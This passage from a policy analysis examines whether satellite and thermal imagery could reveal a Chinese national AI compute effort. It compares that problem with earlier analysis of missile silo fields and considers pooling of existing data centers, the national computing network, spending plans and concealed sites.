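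In the Bayesian example, the silo fields had a very large likelihood ratio because no company builds a hundred missile silos. Once an analyst had ruled out wind turbines, hardly any commercial explanation remained. With data centers, a sharper image can correct a mistake about the cooling equipment, but no image can show who the customer is, whatever its resolution.

The design clue is also less useful for data centers. The silos at Jilantai gave analysts a design they could tie to the military, but the known data center designs come from Alibaba, Huawei, VNET and the state carriers, so a match points to a company. The spacing at Yumen made military sense because an attacker would have to target each silo separately, and data centers have no comparable layout that only a state would want. Fast construction is weak evidence of a national effort because Chinese companies that lease out data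 centers build quickly for any paying customer.

Even the silo images left the contents uncertain. Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking that China would build more silos than missiles and move the missiles around, while Eveleth was neutral. Five years later, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 silos. They searched images from several companies and found no widespread loading, but they say this doesn't mean it hasn't happened. If analysts can't tell whether a silo in the open desert holds a missile, satellite images are unlikely to show them which project is using a chip.

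The security features described in the silo work may still be useful signs at data centers. Kristensen and colleagues describe a perimeter around the whole of both silo fields, and possible air defense sites nearby. A new fence around several companies' data centers, or air defenses beside a campus, would be a stronger sign of a national effort than another 100 MW. A fence around one building would be weak evidence, because banks and government agencies guard their data centers too.

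### Pooling without building

All five measures rely on detecting construction or empty halls, so they could miss a national effort in which the state pooled chips by reassigning or linking existing data centers.

China is building much of what a national effort would need. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national platform meant "to centrally pool the nation's computing resources". The platform is connecting provincial platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, and more than 70 transmission corridors already link the main computing hubs and regions. The industry ministry says it can now monitor computing power nationwide. An engineer at a state research academy told China Daily that the focus of policy had shifted from building facilities to whether the government can see and schedule the resources and whether companies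 use them.

So far the platform is a marketplace, with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that officials want computing to be as easy to use as a light switch and expect the work to take decades. A consolidated effort would take chips away from most of those users, though a working network would make that easier.

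Spending is a poor guide to whether a national effort is under way. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported a five-year plan for connected computing hubs, most of them run by China Mobile and China Telecom. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that the plan would join the country's scattered facilities into one grid by 2028. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had announced the same figure in January 2025, and calls it "peanuts". Trivium China has a point, because the plan comes to $59 billion a year, or about $15 billion a quarter, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, by the count of Everlyn and colleagues.

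*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as one, perhaps with only about 5,000 chips at each, so it recommends tracking chips more than buildings. China's chips would make linking sites harder than that paper suggests. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that the domestic chips are divided among dozens of developers, have high defect rates, and depend on software that often crashes. Huawei's software may have improved since July 2025, but linking Nvidia and Huawei chips in one training run would still be awkward.

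The state could avoid the worst of this by choosing similar sites. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Horinger campus and VNET's campus in Ulanqab both use mostly 910Cs, and together they have nearly 30% as much computing capacity as the pooled 910C stock. Taking over all the AI computing that officials report for Inner Mongolia would raise that figure to more than half without any new construction.

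Hidden sites could add to the total, though probably not by much. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100e under water if it cared more about secrecy than cost, but that satellites could probably track the construction. Underground sites would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a state could disguise the digging as mining, but other countries might find them more easily once they were built. A site with 100,000 H100e would hold under 5% of the national stock, and hiding just the 910Cs would take seven sites of that size.

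If the state pooled existing chips without building new data centers, satellite images could still help analysts estimate the most computing the known campuses could supply to a project, by adding up their power. If that maximum is 200,000 H100e for a group of linked sites, a claim that they are running a million H100e is wrong, however well the network connects them.

Thermal images could show a change in how data halls are used. If half-empty halls belonging to several companies warmed up within the same few weeks, someone might have assigned them a common job, or a large shipment of chips might have arrived. If the state moved chips between halls instead of linking them where they were, some halls would go cold while others filled, and an analyst might see trucks at both. These changes would be easiest to interpret with a year of earlier night images of the same halls, but no one appears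 to have published such images for western China.

New cables are a less promising clue. The trenches at Yumen were visible because they crossed empty desert, but the main computing hubs already have fiber connections, so reassigning them would require only new instructions to the people or software that schedule the work. If the project were secret, fences and checkpoints might follow, perhaps months later. The first outside evidence would more likely come from customers who had suddenly lost their capacity.
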